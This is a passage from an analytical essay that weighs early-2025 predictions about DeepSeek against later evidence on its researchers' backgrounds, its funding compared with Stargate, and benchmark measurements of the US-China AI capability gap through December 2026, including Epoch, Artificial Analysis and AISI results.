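Zegart and Johnston (2025) tested this picture in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, a paper for Stanford University's Hoover Institution. They used OpenAlex, a public catalog of research, to look up the careers of the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's first five papers. Of the 201 with known affiliations, 111 (55%) had only studied or worked at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had been affiliated with an American institution, 31 of them for just one year.

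Zegart and Johnston disagreed with the popular account of how experienced DeepSeek's team was, arguing that it was "not so green after all". Their evidence is mixed. The median DeepSeek author had 249 citations, against 338 for the median author on OpenAI's o1 paper, but DeepSeek's authors were slightly ahead on the h-index, a measure that rewards a steady run of cited papers.

The study's data is also unreliable in places because OpenAlex has to match papers to people, and many Chinese researchers share a name. The study lists Liang Wenfeng among researchers who moved repeatedly between China and the United States, while Xinmin Weekly describes him as educated entirely in China. It also gives some DeepSeek authors current posts at places such as Boston Children's Hospital. Mix-ups like these would mostly add other people's foreign affiliations and citations to the team's records. The share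 of purely Chinese careers is therefore probably higher than 55%, and the team is probably less experienced than the study suggests, both of which fit the guests' description.

The share hardly changed as the company grew. In a June update covering seven papers and 356 authors, the Hoover Institution (2026) found that 145 of the 271 with known affiliations (53.5%) had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions. Median citations rose from 249 to 681, partly because other researchers were citing DeepSeek's recent papers.

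These figures support the essay's confidence that China can train such researchers at home, but they don't show that Chinese and American researchers are equally good, which the essay only assumed for the sake of argument. Liang thought the two groups had almost the same ability, but that Chinese researchers had fallen somewhat behind because they had fewer chips and so had fewer experiments to learn from. Liang was also more worried than the January guests about people leaving, and called keeping the team together DeepSeek's only core interest.

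### Money

Several guests doubted that OpenAI and its partners could pay for the $500 billion Stargate plan. SoftBank was to supply most of the money but didn't have enough cash, so it would have to borrow against its assets. OpenAI was short of money too, and the other partners were mainly contributing technology. One guest expected the spending to take four or five years and thought the full sum would be hard to reach. Even a much smaller Stargate, though, would have been far larger than anything DeepSeek could build.

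DeepSeek's money came from a different source, Liang's quantitative hedge fund High-Flyer. One guest said that quantitative trading was in a sense DeepSeek's business model. It let the lab treat revenue as a low priority and concentrate on research. Another guest argued that a research culture lasts only if a company has enough money and can plan far ahead, and thought DeepSeek and ByteDance met both conditions.

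By 2026 the hedge fund could no longer meet DeepSeek's funding needs alone. DeepSeek's first outside round raised roughly 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), including 20 billion from Liang personally, 10 billion from Tencent and 5 billion from the battery maker CATL, according to a Chinese article translated by Sinocism (2026). A state AI fund contributed 1 billion. The round was partly meant to keep staff, who received valuable share options. After the record of the investor meeting leaked, Liang reportedly paused a new funding round and again postponed plans to list DeepSeek on the stock market, according to ChinaTalk.

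The whole first round equals about 1.5% of the sum announced for Stargate. One investor at Liang's meeting said leading AI companies around the world were each investing on the scale of $100 billion. Liang agreed that Chinese companies invested much less, and said even the full 50 billion yuan wouldn't pay for a model as large as the biggest American ones.

Yet in mid-2026, chip supply limited DeepSeek more than money did. Liang wanted to spend the money on Nvidia chips within six months but couldn't find enough at a reasonable price. He said the purchasing team would be doing very well to spend 20 billion yuan (about $3 billion) that year. He also thought China wasted some of its chips because too many companies were training their own large models, while the United States concentrated its resources in about three companies.

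## Do later measurements bear its estimates out?

Until the summer of 2026, most measurements put Chinese models' lag within or close to the January guest's range of 3 to 9 months. They test different abilities and count the lag from different starting points, so their results often conflict on whether the gap was closing. Since October 2026, the best-known ranking has shown a wide American lead, partly because the company behind it changed the tests.

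### Epoch AI's index

The broadest record is the Capabilities Index of Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score for each model. The pseudonymous newsletter writer scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains how it works. Each benchmark has a difficulty, which is the capability a model needs to score 50% on it, and a slope, which is how sharply scores rise around that point. In its standard form the formula is:

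predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A statistical fit then finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best match all the known results. This makes it possible to compare models that haven't taken all the same tests.

Epoch measures the lag in months by taking the best Chinese score on each day since 2023 and counting back to the last day when the leading American model was no better. Scores within one point count as equal. The lag averaged seven months, peaked at 14 months in May 2024, just before a Chinese model passed GPT-4, and never fell below four months. On this wider set of tests, R1 trailed by more than the six weeks that separated it from o1.

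The lag grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears. The guest spoke six days after R1's release, when the lag had just dropped.

Epoch's data stop at the end of 2025. No Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, released that April, so the lag was a little over eight months. The best Chinese models scored about 145.3 and o3 scored 146.8. If the Chinese models had scored half a point higher, Epoch would have counted them as o3's equals and measured the lag from a later American model, probably xAI's Grok 4, released in July. The lag would then have been almost three months shorter. The margins of error on these scores are several points wide.

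### Votes and hacking tests

Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (May 2025) put the lag at three to six months and shrinking. The security company relied mainly on public Elo ratings, which score models by head-to-head votes like those on LMSYS. A model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time. As with Yi-Lightning, a high rating doesn't show that programmers will prefer the model at work.

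*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), compares how well open-weight and closed models can break into computer systems, but both of the recent open-weight models it covers are Chinese. On 70 short tasks, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. AISI also had the models attack simulated company networks on their own. One attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, while V4-Pro did worse.

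AISI concluded that the lag was 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It warned against applying the result to abilities other than hacking. It also said the result didn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat the big jumps in hacking ability that two American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April 2026. Some press coverage, such as NDTV's, reported the 4 to 7 months without mentioning that AISI had tested only hacking. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the more general gap between open and closed models at 4 to 8 months, based on other organizations' data.

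### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* began, "America's commanding lead in advanced AI is gone." In April, the US government's AI testing center had put DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind. K3 beat the best American models in a public vote on front-end coding (building the visible part of a website). Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, gave it 57 on its Intelligence Index, third in the world. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) put the top three within three points of one another.

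The gap seemed to be closing before K3 appeared. Stanford HAI wrote in its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) that it had "closed almost completely". Bloomberg Intelligence put China's performance shortfall at 6% in June, down from an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026).

Scaling01 calculated that K3 lagged by 1.2 to 1.6 months on Artificial Analysis's index and by 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch's, using a preliminary Epoch score that scaling01 worked out from the first results. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. Agent tasks and short programming problems, which suited K3, made up 58% of Artificial Analysis's index. Epoch's index includes FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, on which K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

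Both figures measure how long ago American models were as good as K3. A Chinese lab can take much longer to match today's best American model. Scaling01's trend line projected that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic launched it for selected users. The January guest was comparing past results, so the range of 3 to 9 months is best read as an estimate of how long ago American models were as good as Chinese ones.

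None of these measurements fully accounts for models that labs have not released. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, about 15 weeks before the public got a model of similar strength, Fable 5. For months, then, the best model inside Anthropic was ahead of anything the public could test. This doesn't affect K3's backward-looking lag, because K3 was well below the level of those models.

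### The October revision

By early December K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was the highest-ranked Chinese model on Artificial Analysis's index, but only twelfth overall. The AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng gives the scores from version 5.0.2 of the index in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon had 62, and K3.1 Pro had 47. Around late October, Artificial Analysis's *Kimi* page listed K3.1 Pro at 46. The company regraded all models on one of the tests in November, which may explain the extra point.

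K3's 57 in July and K3.1 Pro's 47 in December come from different tests, so they don't mean that Moonshot's models got worse. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists what changed in October. Three new tests took up 40% of the index:

| New test | What models do | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Change the code of real open-source software | 15% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Carry out scientific work on a computer | 15% |
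| HLE-Diamond | Answer 1,000 hard reasoning and knowledge questions | 10% |

The company also switched to a harder set of physics problems and dropped several older tests, including GDPval-AA, a test of professional work that had counted for 10%. Moonshot's K3 had beaten Claude Opus 4.8 on GDPval-AA.

Some of the new tests give no credit for partly finished work. In FrontierCode, a model that fails one essential check gets zero for the whole task. This scoring can turn a small difference in reliability into a large difference in points, as the DeepSeek essay argued about agents.

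Qi thinks the revision was reasonable, because long programming and research tasks matter more now than questions about facts. If so, the American lead in July was wider than the older tests showed. But the new tests explain only part of K3.1 Pro's fall from fourth place, which Qi says was its rank on the previous version. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon both came out in November and would probably have pushed it down anyway.

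Converting the 18-point gap into months requires knowing when an American model first scored 47 on the same version. The gap is 28% of the leader's score. On 9 October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) had put the gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. American labs are unlikely to have extended their lead that much in two months, so most of the difference probably comes from how each figure was calculated.

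### Explanations for the American lead

Qi lists limits on computing power among the causes, noting that training agents now takes a lot of it. American labs have also made distillation harder. After reporting a larger campaign in September, Anthropic took further steps to stop outsiders from collecting Claude's reasoning in bulk. Some models from OpenAI and Google now compete with Chinese models on cost.

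Qi's main worry is that American labs now use their best models to develop the next ones, so a lead in models also gives them a lead in research speed. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR thought AI's help with the research was probably the main reason.

The timing counts against this explanation, because K3 came close to the American leaders in July 2026, nine months after the speed-up began. The gap narrowed during those months, though faster research at Anthropic may have taken time to show up in released models. Qi accepts that there isn't yet enough evidence of a lasting difference in speed. It is just as uncertain how much Chinese labs lose without distillation.

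A simpler explanation is that K3 came out just before a new generation of American models. Scaling01 argued in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back stronger models, and that the apparent catch-up would disappear once they released them. Axios noted that models then in development could restore some of the American lead. The American releases that autumn fit this explanation well. If it is right, the gap could shrink again with the next big Chinese release.

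In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) raises a different objection, that China's strength is having dozens of strong developers, while the United States has three leading ones. That matters for how widely Chinese models spread and how well the industry would survive one company's failure, but it doesn't shorten the lag of the best Chinese model.

### Kai-Fu Lee's estimates

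Kai-Fu Lee, who runs a venture capital firm as well as 01.AI, has estimated the gap at three months when DeepSeek was released and perhaps 12 after Gemini took the lead. The lag in Epoch's index varied much less. It never fell below four months and was about seven when Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Lee's average of about six months is close to Epoch's, so his estimates for particular moments are less reliable than his average.

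### How the early-2025 judgments held up

The estimates in months since R1 can be set beside the guest's range of 3 to 9:

| Source | What it measured | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded Future, May 2025 | Mainly public Elo ratings | 3–6 |
| AISI, models from January–September 2025 | Hacking, open-weight against closed | 6–10 |
| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | Many benchmarks combined | About 8 |
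| US testing center, April 2026 | DeepSeek's newest model | About 8 |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking, open-weight against closed | 4–7 |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Epoch's index, preliminary | 4.4–5.3 |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis's index | 1.2–1.6 |

The range has held up well for a remark with no stated method. Only the last figure falls wholly outside it, and that figure comes from an index that suited K3. The guest also seems right that the gap was shorter in some areas, since K3 came first in front-end coding. Another guest had suggested that China could follow in multimodality next. Qi now ranks ByteDance's Seedance among the world's leading video generators, which Artificial Analysis's mostly text-based index doesn't cover. The range remains untested for December 2026, because nobody has estimated the new American lead in months.

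The DeepSeek essay put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the first tier, and that ranking has held up too. According to Qi, those three companies held essentially all of the top ten places in early December. The essay was also right to put DeepSeek above Meta's Llama. Epoch scores R1 at 139.3 and Llama 4 Maverick at 132.7, even though Maverick came out more than two months later.

The claim that DeepSeek was "still far away" from the first tier is harder to defend on Epoch's scores. OpenAI's o3-mini was less than two points ahead of R1, and the full o3, then still unreleased, was more than seven points ahead. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the essay's main example, scored 134.9, below R1. The essay also praised its low price, which Epoch's index doesn't measure.

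The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet also scored below R1, at 134.1, although many programmers preferred it. The essay's evidence from people at work reflected this preference better than the index did.
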